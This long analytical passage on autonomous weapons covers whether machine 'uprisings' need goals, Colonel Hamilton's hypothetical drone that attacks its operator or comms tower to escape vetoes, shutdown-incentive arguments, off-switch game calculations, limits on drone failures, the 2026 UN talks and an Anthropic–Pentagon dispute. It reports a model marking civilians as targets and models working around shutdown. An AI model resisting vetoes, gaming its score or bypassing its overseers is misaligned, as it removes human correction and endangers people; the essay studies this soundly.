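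Whether people could stop the fighting depends on how long it lasts. Nobody has time to stop an exchange that is over in 33 seconds. In a longer one, a drone would probably obey an order to cease fire, but each commander might hesitate to send that order while the other side was still shooting. The fighting could kill as many people as an uprising even if nearly every drone did what its army had built it to do.

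## Whether an uprising needs sentience, goals or a will to resist

The drones in the border fight returned fire because of a written rule, not anger. People who warn of machines "turning on" their makers usually imply something more than rule-following, and they often conflate three things: sentience, which is the capacity for felt experience such as pain or fear; the pursuit of a goal, which means adjusting one's actions until some result comes about; and resistance to being stopped.

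A heat-seeking missile pursues a goal, since it changes course whenever its target turns, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Cavalry horses had both feelings and goals, yet for centuries they still carried their riders towards enemy guns.

### What the four tests require

Weapons can meet three of the four tests for an uprising without sentience, goals or resistance. A shared error, such as mistaking snow-covered tractors for tanks, is enough to make a thousand drones act against their operators' intent. Drones that pass on a false report act together, even though each only follows a rule for accepting reports.

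*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about human control in general. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it. An army whose drones keep hitting tractors has lost some control over its campaign, although nothing else has taken charge.

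The remaining test is whether the weapons continue despite attempts to stop them. A drone that has lost its radio link passes without having any goal, but only until its battery runs out. Suppose people tried to stop the weapons by radio, then cut off their fuel supply, then attacked the base where they recharge. Barring luck, the weapons could continue only by responding to each attempt in a new way, which requires goal-directed behaviour.

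In the preprint *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls a system goal-directed if its behaviour closely matches what would maximise some objective. Researchers can measure how well an objective fits without settling what the machine "really" wants. The behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face fits the objective of a better score quite well, since they tried one route after another to get one. Their investigators could explain the attack without asking whether the agents felt anything.

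A machine could resist being switched off without being sentient. Fear might give a sentient machine a reason to resist, but the resistance would come from the goal of staying on, which a machine could have without fear. Sentience therefore makes little difference to how dangerous a machine is, though it would matter a great deal to whether people wrong the machine by destroying it.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

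The best-known story of a weapon resisting its operator describes a test that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023. Willison (2023), a software developer, quotes part of the Society's report of the talk on his blog. In the report, a drone in a simulated test had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final "go/no go". Training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred result, so the drone treated each "no-go" as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

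TheBlaze quoted Hamilton as saying that the trainers then taught the drone it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

The story spread around the world on 1 June. An Air Force spokeswoman denied it the next day, saying, "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation," according to Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the thought experiment came from outside the military, according to a notice quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. He still considered the outcome plausible.

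The story is not evidence about any real drone, but simple arithmetic shows its logic. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and earns one point for each site it destroys, and the operator vetoes three of the strikes. The drone earns 7 points if it obeys and 10 if it ignores the vetoes. Ignoring them would be another example of specification gaming, because the designers wanted the drone to destroy only approved sites, but the score counts every site equally.

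Designers could try to repair the score in several ways. The table is based on the assumptions that the drone can physically fire without permission and that an operator who is dead or cut off cannot veto anything.

| Scoring rule | Obey every veto | Kill the operator first | Destroy the tower first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per site destroyed | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Same, minus 5 points for killing the operator | 7 | 5 | 10 |
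| Same as the first rule, plus 1 point per veto obeyed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Same as the first rule, plus 2 points per veto obeyed | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 point per site destroyed with a "go" | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty for killing the operator protects the operator but not the tower, and designers who rely on penalties have to anticipate every such workaround. Rewarding the drone for obedience is also hard to get right. One point per veto makes obeying and rebelling worth the same. With two points, a veto is worth more than a strike, so the drone would do best by proposing targets that the operator is sure to refuse, earning 20 points for ten refusals.

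Counting only approved strikes works much better, because a dead operator can't approve any. The Society's phrase "go/no go" suggests that the drone needed a "go" for each strike. If so, Hamilton's story works only if the system had a flaw, either treating silence as permission or also rewarding unapproved strikes. Otherwise, killing the operator would not raise the drone's score.

Even under the best rule in the table, the drone has an incentive to win approvals. If the operator relies on the drone's reports, the drone would score higher by making doubtful sites sound certain. Clark argues that this kind of influence is harder to rule out than violence. A goal that includes human welfare would exclude killing the people who hold the veto, but a drone with that goal could still influence them never to use it.

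A drone will also not attack someone merely because doing so would raise its score. If it learned by reinforcement learning, it must have attacked the operator during training, probably by accident at first, and earned more points afterwards. That requires a simulator in which the drone can hit the operator and the vetoes stop when he dies. A drone that did not learn the attack this way needs software that plans ahead and represents where the vetoes come from. A frozen model that recognises missile sites, combined with a written rule for attacking them, has neither that training nor that software, and it is scored only during training.

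Wood (2023), a philosopher at Ghent University, argued in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that even a real simulation with this result would have been no reason for panic. He pointed out that armies test weapons to find such faults, and that a drone that fired on its operator would fail the Pentagon's review. He worried that public outrage over failed tests would teach developers to hide them.

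Wood is right about a fault that shows up in a simulator. But he also discusses a proposal by two writers at the US Army War College to put robots into situations for which they are badly organised or equipped and let them explore new ways of fighting. He concedes that a drone that gets round its operator has taken a step towards this. An army that trains its weapons to get round obstacles will have to make sure that they don't learn to treat its own officers as obstacles. A test that only checks whether the operator survives would miss an attack on the tower.

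### Does every goal give a reason to resist?

Some researchers believe that Hamilton's drone illustrates a general rule. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself, even if survival is not itself one of its goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats a short version by Stuart Russell, a co-author: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

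In symbols, let V be how much of its goal a machine achieves if it keeps running, and let q be the probability that people stop it before it achieves anything. Its expected achievement is

(1 − q) × V

Anything that lowers q, the chance of being stopped, raises this number, whether V counts cups of coffee or destroyed radars. But if an action lowers q by d and also reduces what the machine can achieve by c, it is worthwhile only when d × V is greater than c. With ten radars to destroy, cutting q from 30 to 10 percent raises the expected number destroyed by two, so an action that used up the time or missiles needed to destroy three would not be worthwhile.

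A weapon's incentive to resist recall has little to do with a wish to live. A one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target, so its goal doesn't require it to survive the attack, but a recall order ten seconds before impact would still prevent it from achieving that goal.

A machine may have many goals, and following instructions may be one of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying switched on can help with one goal without helping with all of them taken together. His dog, for example, picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once asked to drop it, he prefers to do that. Thorstad also examines a formal argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that an agent will prevent a shutdown if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the shutdown button. But Thornley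 assumes that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. A designer could try to build an agent that does care about tampering.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the effect is strong even for goals picked at random. According to Clark, Gallow found only biases towards certain choices and would not put the chance that such an agent acts to promote its own survival above 50%. Clark replies that an early shutdown hinders any goal that takes time to achieve. He concedes that an argument establishes "an incentive, not a prediction" if it gives the direction of an effect but not its size.

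The opposing view is that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 article about Facebook's AI expert, Yann LeCun, for this position. On this view, intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and many brilliant people work for someone less clever without trying to replace them. People compete for power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, but a target-recognition model has no such history.

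This is convincing about drives, but the incentive to avoid a veto depends instead on a machine having a lasting goal, being able to plan, and representing the fact that people may stop it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which machines will have these three properties. The autonomous weapons that armies are known to field lack at least the third. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger expect advanced AI to arm itself against rivals, but even they set aside robots run by narrow AI. Language models come closer to having all three properties. In recent tests, some have worked around a shutdown to finish a task, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions greatly reduced this and that the evidence is limited.

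### The off-switch game

A machine that could resist might still have a good reason not to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for such a reason in a simple game between a robot and a person. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the person. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

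Suppose the action is a strike on a building that looks like a missile site. The strike is worth +1 if the drone is right, with probability 0.9, and −5 if the building is a clinic, with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

Now suppose the operator knows what the building is. If the drone waits, she allows the good strike and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

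0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Waiting scores 0.5 higher than acting because the operator prevents an expected harm of 0.5. The drone does better by leaving its off switch alone, even though it calculates a 90 percent chance that she will not need it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or shutting down, and it is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad.

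The result depends on whether the machine treats a veto as evidence that the strike would be a mistake, as it does in the off-switch game. For Hamilton's drone, a veto meant only a lost point, because the score gave the same reward for a vetoed site as for any other. A machine that treats vetoes as random has no reason to wait for one. If the operator allows strikes at random with probability p, waiting is worth only 0.4p, which is never more than acting at once.

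Earlier researchers tried to adjust a machine's rewards so that it would tolerate being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. The drone came close to this indifference when it earned one point for each veto it obeyed. A machine that is uncertain about its objective, by contrast, has a reason to keep the switch.

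### When waiting stops paying

Real operators make mistakes. Let e be the chance that the operator gives the wrong answer, whether the strike is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e × (−5) = 0.9 − 1.4e

This exceeds 0.4 as long as e is below about 36 percent, so the drone should defer even to a fairly poor operator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the opposite example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would be a bad judge of when to stop, so the toddler should not have an off switch.

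The margin shrinks quickly when the machine is overconfident. If the true chance of a good strike is 0.9 and the operator is wrong 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.76, nearly twice as much as acting. But if the drone's model estimates that chance at 0.99, the drone calculates that acting is worth 0.94 and waiting about 0.89, so it bypasses the operator. Learned classifiers are often overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, so a drone built on this principle could stop deferring where it most needed a second opinion. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing, by its own estimate, from even a perfect operator.

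*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot does for any kind of belief and any pattern of human error, since the original assumptions about both were "typically not realistic". The original game also assumes that asking does not reduce the robot's payoff. If asking reduces the drone's payoff by 0.5 or more, because the launcher drives away during the delay or the radio signal reveals the drone's position to the enemy, acting at once is at least as good as asking even a perfect operator. A machine with another way to learn what people want might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

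A perfect operator may also know less than the machine about the situation. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, invented a case in which an assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the code suits only one of them. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

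| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer with the new system | −1 | +5 |

The person knows only whether the computer has the old or new system, and the assistant knows only which system its code is for. If the assistant always asks before running the code, a person with the old system refuses, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a person with the new system agrees, because the average of −1 and +5 is positive. The expected value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the expected value is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The two do better when the assistant sometimes bypasses the person, even though the person has made no mistake.

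If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could decide correctly every time, and always asking would be worth 2. A drone with a working video link can do roughly this. When the link is jammed, the drone has the camera images and the operator knows where the clinics and friendly troops are, but neither can pass that information to the other. Partial remedies can make matters worse. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or the machine less, made the machine defer less often.

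An army could refuse this bargain by requiring a "go" for every strike and accepting the loss of some good strikes. A veto is valuable partly because it can prevent disasters that nobody thought to include in the calculation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues similarly that an off switch should work even if designers have made critical errors elsewhere. It recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify rigorously. Such a module may be enough for a weapon that cannot plan, but a weapon that can plan must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module. The off-switch game is one attempt to ensure this.

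### From sub-goals to goals

In her University of Oxford essay, Heather Roff worried that a weapon able to change its sub-goals might one day change its overall goals too. She also worried that it might decide which orders to follow, or at least which tasks to carry out under a general order.

Suppose a commander orders a group of drones to clear a valley of air defences. The sub-goals might be to find the radars, stay out of range of the missiles, and return to recharge. If the drones find a radar in a wood, they might replace one sub-goal with another, such as waiting for the radar to move. This is ordinary planning, and the drones are still trying to clear the valley. If a system stores its objective separately and only searches for ways to achieve it, changing its sub-goals will not change the objective.

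Such a system could still become dangerous by adopting a sub-goal like "keep the operator from interfering". Hamilton's imaginary drone did this while its original goal stayed the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom predicts almost the opposite of what Roff does. He expects capable machines to protect their goals from change, because a machine that acquires a new goal will probably not achieve the old one.

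Roff's worry fits a different kind of machine, one that keeps training in service and whose learned weights produce both the goal and the ways of reaching it. If the patrol drone that earns points for protecting a convoy continues training during its mission, each successful attack on an approaching vehicle strengthens whatever in the weights led to the attack. After enough successful attacks, the drone may attack approaching vehicles even when there is no convoy to protect. The sub-goal of attacking vehicles would then have become a goal that no designer chose.

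She thought this was most dangerous in a weapon that could also write and check its own code and had become nearly impossible to hack. The defences that stop an enemy from hacking the weapon may also stop an owner who has to break in to regain control.

Roff also saw a dilemma in machines that can refuse orders. People would want a fairly intelligent weapon to reject an illegal order, but a weapon that can refuse might also reject a lawful one. It might even accept an unjust order because it had learned that unjust acts were the quickest way to its goal. Designers can avoid part of this dilemma by letting a weapon decline an order to fire but never an order to cease fire. A weapon that wrongly refuses to stop is the beginning of an uprising, whereas one that wrongly refuses to attack may lose a battle.

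### Who answers for the dead

Goals and incentives help explain what a machine did, but people can misuse the explanation. Roff and Peter Asaro both feared that officials could excuse an atrocity as a malfunction. Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the excuse might work because a war crime conviction depends on intent. If nobody intended what the weapons did, prosecutors may be unable to convict anyone.

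In principle, the law could hold whoever deployed a weapon fully responsible for everything it does. Asaro said that in practice people are not held responsible for events they did not anticipate. Roff added that the law of war has no doctrine of negligence, as civil law does, and that sometimes nobody can be held responsible even for recklessness. Asaro also knew of no mechanism in international law that would let the victims of a missile sue its manufacturer, as people hit by a self-driving car can. Lawsuits against carmakers push them to make their cars safer.

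This gap is older than autonomous weapons. The inquiry into the Iran Air shootdown cleared the captain who gave the order, and US Central Command found no negligence in the loss of the Tornado. Autonomy could widen the gap, because the longer a weapon operates after launch, the easier it is for a commander to say he could not have known what would happen. Roff answered that commanders have to weigh the harm to civilians before every attack. A commander who fields a weapon that moves from one attack to the next without further approval has in effect handed this judgement to a machine. She considered that illegal, and also impossible, because nobody can transfer a moral duty to something that isn't a moral agent.

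Calling a massacre an uprising implies that the weapons intended it, which shifts blame from the people who built and launched them to machines that no court can usefully punish. Calling it a glitch also shifts blame, though less, by implying that nobody intended it. Lack of intent is a weak defence if somebody predicted the deaths. A commander who knows his drones' error rate and launches them anyway accepts the likely number of deaths, even if he doesn't intend any particular one. Investigators can ask who approved the software, who wrote the order, and who decided to launch the weapons without a way to recall them. In Hamilton's story, they would also ask who awarded points for destroying sites that the operator had vetoed.

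Asaro warns against blaming robots, but in the same interview he repeated a story in which one was to blame. He mentioned a South African test in which an "automatic weapon system" went wrong and shot people in the observation stands. He almost certainly meant the shooting at Lohatlha, where the gun was in manual mode and the dead were soldiers in the line of guns.

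## What keeps a failure local, and what would let it grow

Drones that attack the wrong people stop when they run out of power or ammunition, no matter who or what caused the failure, and even if nobody can reach them by radio. How much harm they do first depends mostly on the type of weapon and on whether people keep launching it.

### The most that a thousand drones could do

The Switchblade is a small American attack drone that a soldier launches from a tube. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018) lists a weight of 2.7 kg, a range of 10 km and a charge that can destroy a light vehicle. According to its maker, the version from that period could fly for about 15 minutes and had a cruising speed of about 100 km/h. The soldier normally picks the target on a screen. Suppose an army has a target-recognition model pick the target instead, and the model is wrong about everything.

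The army launches 1,000 of these drones from one place. Each destroys itself in its only attack, so they can make at most 1,000 wrongful attacks. If every drone hits a vehicle with four people in it and kills them all, 4,000 people die. The last drone is down about 15 minutes after the last launch. The published range may only be the distance at which the radio link still works, so a drone that needed no link might fly for the full 15 minutes and cover 25 km. All the victims would still be within 25 km of the launch site, an area of about 2,000 square kilometres (π × 25²), somewhat larger than Greater London.

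For any weapon, the number of wrongful attacks can't exceed

N × m

where N is the number of weapons launched and m is the number of attacks each can make before somebody reloads it. A bad update or a chain of false reports can bring a fleet closer to this limit, but it can't raise the limit, because software doesn't add explosives.

Some weapons have a much higher m. A ship's gun draws on the ship's magazine and power supply, and a large drone may carry several missiles. Turchin thought that a drone able to kill between 10 and 100 unprotected people would weigh at least 10 kg, which would make it more expensive and easier to shoot down than a small one.

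The limit also resets with every launch. An army that sends out 1,000 Switchblades a day and takes three days to learn that something is wrong could make 3,000 wrongful attacks. Such a delay is quite likely with one-way drones, because none of them returns with a recording and the first reports of dead farmers may come from the enemy, whom the officers don't believe. Roff dismissed the empty hangar because people decide when to launch, but people who don't know about a fault will keep launching.

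### What would remove the physical limits

Longer endurance is the easiest change to imagine. Turchin expected small combustion engines to carry drones hundreds of times further than batteries do, perhaps 1,000 km. He also considered solar-charged drones, which would rest most of the time and cover perhaps 10 km a day, but could wander for a long time if lost on a battlefield. He compared them to landmines, which kill people decades after a war but cannot move to find targets. Weather and wear on their moving parts would stop many of these drones.

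A solar drone with one charge can still make only one attack, so endurance spreads the danger over more time and space without adding to the number of attacks. Automatic rearming would add to it. Suppose that machines at a base recharge and reload every drone that returns, and that a tenth of the drones crash or break on each flight. A drone then makes ten flights on average. If it makes one attack per flight, 1,000 drones can make about 10,000 attacks, provided the depot holds that many charges. (These numbers are invented.)

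The fleet would then be limited by the number of drones in the depot, and only automatic manufacture could remove that limit. A factory that built 100 drones a day could sustain a fleet that lost 100 a day, as long as parts, explosives and electricity kept arriving. Turchin lists robotic factories, 3D printing and factories that partly copy themselves among the developments that could make drones cheap. No army is known to run such a supply chain without people, and any worker along it could interrupt it by locking a store or cutting the power.

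Switching off the chargers would be harder if autonomous weapons guarded the base. A guard drone that had learned to attack whatever approaches could keep engineers out, so the attacks could continue. An army could avoid this by putting the power switch outside the area the weapons defend.

### Limits that designers build in

Designers can set limits that end a drone's attack before its battery runs out. Turchin mentions two simple restrictions, that a drone turn itself off after ten hours and that it stay inside a defined area. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also calls for limits on time and area. These limits need different things to work, so an enemy's jamming affects them differently.

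| Limit | What it needs | Effect of jamming or lost contact |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A clock | None |
| Self-deactivation | A timer and a working mechanism | None |
| Area boundary | The weapon's own position | False or missing satellite signals can shift the boundary |
| Supervision | A link from the weapon to a person | The person sees nothing |
| Stop command | A link from a person to the weapon | The order doesn't arrive |
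| Permission that expires | A clock and a link | The weapon stops attacking |

A geographic boundary fails gradually when a drone loses satellite navigation. The drone can still estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows as it flies. If the error is 1 percent of the distance flown, the estimate is off by 250 metres after 25 km, which is enough for the drone to treat a village outside the boundary as inside it.

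Self-deactivation has a precedent in the rules for landmines. The UN convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons also covers anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. At most one in ten of these mines may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and with a backup that disables the rest, at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A similar rule for drones would allow one live weapon in a fleet of 1,000 and would not prevent a failure in the first hour.

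A stop command can halt drones quickly when the radio link works. If each broadcast reaches each drone with probability 0.9, and the chances are independent, three broadcasts leave about one drone in 1,000 still attacking. But the chances are not independent under jamming. If an enemy has jammed a whole valley, a drone there that misses the first broadcast will probably miss the other two as well.

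Under the last limit in the table, the weapon may attack only while it holds a recent permission, which its operators renew by radio, say every five minutes. If they don't renew it, the attacks end within five minutes, even if nobody can reach the weapon. But an enemy can then disarm the whole fleet by jamming the radio signal. A permission that expired too soon would also defeat the purpose of drones built to finish an attack under jamming. A compromise would be to let a drone complete the attack it has begun but not search for another target.

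Competition may also weaken these limits. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, discussed this problem in the institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020). Commanders want to know what their own weapons will do, but when weapons fight one another, an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. An enemy who learns where a drone must turn back will keep armoured vehicles just beyond that line. Commanders then have a reason to widen the area, vary it or let the drone improvise. They have less reason to drop a time limit, provided the enemy can't learn it and wait it out.

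### Could drones kill millions?

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released a film about "slaughterbots", fictional palm-sized drones that recognise people and kill them. The film started an argument about whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe. Turchin tried to settle it by turning the objections into conditions that would have to be met for such a catastrophe to happen. Drones would have to become extremely cheap, perhaps less than a dollar each, and defences would have to lag behind them. A great power would have to want swarms as a strategic weapon that could kill civilians. General AI would also have to arrive late, because otherwise superintelligence would become the larger danger before anyone had built the swarms.

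He assumed ten billion people, one drone for each and no defences. At $30 per drone, the price of a cheap toy with a camera in 2018, the fleet would cost $300 billion. He took $100 billion as the most a superpower would spend, or $10 per drone. Mass production might lower the cost further. By the formula he used, each doubling of output cuts the unit cost by about 18 percent. Making 1,000 times as many drones would cut it to a seventh, from $10 to around $1.30 or $1.40.

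The estimate leaves out most of what makes such an attack difficult. Turchin himself points out that a small battery-powered drone flies for about ten minutes and covers a kilometre or two. A billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, and somebody would have to carry them to every inhabited place. He put the chance of extinction from drone swarms at about 1 percent, by judgement rather than calculation, and thought it much more likely that drones would add to the damage of a world war.

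Aguirre made the narrower claim that small anti-personnel drones would qualify as weapons of mass destruction, which he defined as weapons that let one person kill many people without commanding an army. If each drone costs $100, half of them succeed, and delivery doubles the price, each death costs $400, so 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. That is comparable to the cost of a nuclear weapon, and the drones would be far cheaper to develop.

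A critic commenting on the Future of Life Institute essay said that drones at that price fly only about 100 metres, while consumer drones with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. The critic added that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and that the batteries would run out within minutes. The critic accepted that drones would improve, but expected defences to improve too.

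In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions, over a period of minutes to several years. This is a lower threshold than extinction, but they doubted that swarms would reach it soon. A state with nuclear weapons would gain little from swarms, since an American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, not counting the aircraft, while Aguirre's figure for a swarm attack that kills 100,000 people is $40 million. The comparison matters less for a government or group that cannot get nuclear material.

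Their argument from production is much weaker now. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only 2,000 attack drones in a decade, and sales of about five million consumer drones in 2020. Ukrainian officials have since reported making millions of drones a year. (Turchin's projection of 67 million consumer drones sold in 2021 was too high.) At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take two million drones, so production is no longer much of a barrier, but delivery still is. Two million Switchblades would weigh 5,400 tonnes, and people would have to bring them within range of their victims in several parts of the world.

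A state could try to kill a great many people with autonomous weapons on purpose, but it is very hard to do by accident. In Aguirre's mass-destruction argument, and in the terrorist and military attacks that Maas and colleagues examine, somebody chooses to do it. Only Turchin gives accident a large role. In his path to extinction, states build enormous stockpiles for an arms race, and then a mistaken command sends the weapons against everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks, listing a wrong command to a robotic army as human error and slaughterbot swarms as human terror.

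Under the N × m limit, a mistaken command can kill a million people only if at least several hundred thousand weapons are already armed, fuelled and close to them. An army at war might have nearly that many ready along one front, but it is unlikely to in several regions at once. Keeping most drones unarmed and in storage would prevent a mistake on this scale, however good or bad their software is.

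### The way around the limits

A local failure could still lead to a catastrophe if governments' responses escalated to nuclear war, which a drone's limited battery life wouldn't prevent. Maas and colleagues considered this much more dangerous than swarms. They wrote that a single modern nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people. By one estimate they cite, 100 bombs dropped on cities could put two billion people at risk of starvation because smoke would cool the climate, though scientists dispute the models behind it.

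They distinguish intentional escalation, in which a state believes its technology gives it an advantage and strikes first, from several unintentional kinds. In inadvertent escalation, leaders act on false information. In catalytic escalation, a third party tricks two states into fighting. In accidental escalation, no one makes a deliberate, properly informed decision to launch.

One kind of drone could contribute to several of these. Suppose a navy uses autonomous vessels to follow an opponent's nuclear-armed submarines. If the drones track them well, the navy may be tempted to strike first, which would be deliberate. The opponent might also mistake routine surveillance for preparation for a strike and fire while it still can. A navigation error that brought the drones too close could have the same effect. In RAND's wargame, the loss of uncrewed aircraft was enough to make the allied players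 sink a crewed submarine.

Aguirre tried to put a number on this danger. He assumed that a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people, and took estimates of its probability over the next few decades that range from 0.5 to 20 percent. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its value, the expected extra deaths would be

1 billion × 0.005 × 0.1 = 500,000

at the low end and about 140 million at the high end. He thought that replacing soldiers with machines could not save nearly as many.

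Aguirre's critic answered that wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so if automation prevented a quarter of these deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives in thirty years. That is slightly more than Aguirre's lowest figure. The critic conceded that an increase of a tenth would still outweigh the lives saved, but thought that assumption too pessimistic.

Neither the tenth nor the quarter is based on evidence, and changing either one changes the answer a lot. With a billion deaths and a 5 percent chance of war, the expected toll is 50 million, so a relative increase of only 1.3 percent in that chance would cancel the 650,000 lives saved. Nobody can measure a change that small in the probability of an event that has never happened. The calculation still shows that even a slight effect on nuclear risk could matter more than all the drones' direct errors.

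People would still make most of the decisions along this path. Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in automating nuclear launches, and were more worried about people deciding under time pressure with AI supplying some of the information.

### The UN talks in November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules by the end of 2026.

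The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which has more reason than most countries to want such weapons, was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

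The result was a compromise. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quoted campaigners calling the mandate "watered-down". They blamed Russia above all for obstructing the talks. WFTV also reported that Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing these weapons.

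Some observers and former officers think states should prepare for a process outside the convention, like the one that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Enough states would probably take part, since 163 voted at the UN General Assembly in October to call for negotiations. But the countries most likely to field large fleets could stay out, and a ban among the others would not slow a flash war between the countries that stayed out.

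European law doesn't fill the gap either. The EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One American supplier, Anthropic, has tried to set its own limit. In February 2026 the company, which makes the Claude language models, refused to let the US armed forces use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted it to accept all lawful uses. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

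Anthropic argues that today's AI models are not reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The Pentagon answers that a private company should not constrain military action, and government lawyers argued that the restrictions might disable military systems during an operation. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, says Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages about violence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained in a CNBC interview that Anthropic's terms of service ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

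The courts have ruled differently because the Pentagon used two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under a law aimed at adversaries who sabotage military systems. She found the designation "illegal and baseless". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, made under a law that covers anyone able to disrupt the technology. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

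Anthropic and the Pentagon both worry about unreliable software: Anthropic fears that a model will attack when it should not, and the Pentagon fears that it will refuse when it should act. A test published in November supports Anthropic's fear and embarrasses the company. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Vals AI, an American evaluation firm, asked models to mark military targets in pictures. In computer-generated battle scenes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. In 69 percent of its responses to satellite photographs of Minab, it marked the school that an American missile had struck in February. Three OpenAI models never marked the school.

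Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards. Its rules already banned customers from using Claude to build targeting software, but the model often did the task anyway, so a contractual ban works only if somebody enforces it. NDTV doesn't give an error rate for human analysts on the same pictures.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI sets this limit. Its principles, published in July, bar the Pentagon from using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An army could still turn to a company without such a rule, train its own model, or use small attack drones, which don't need a language model to find a tank.

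### Which failures the rules would prevent

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the most detailed of the prominent proposals. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions, which it has proposed since 2021, would require human supervision and limit what the weapons may fire at, where and for how long. The Future of Life Institute would also start by banning slaughterbots (autonomous weapons that kill people), and would leave missile defences largely unrestricted.

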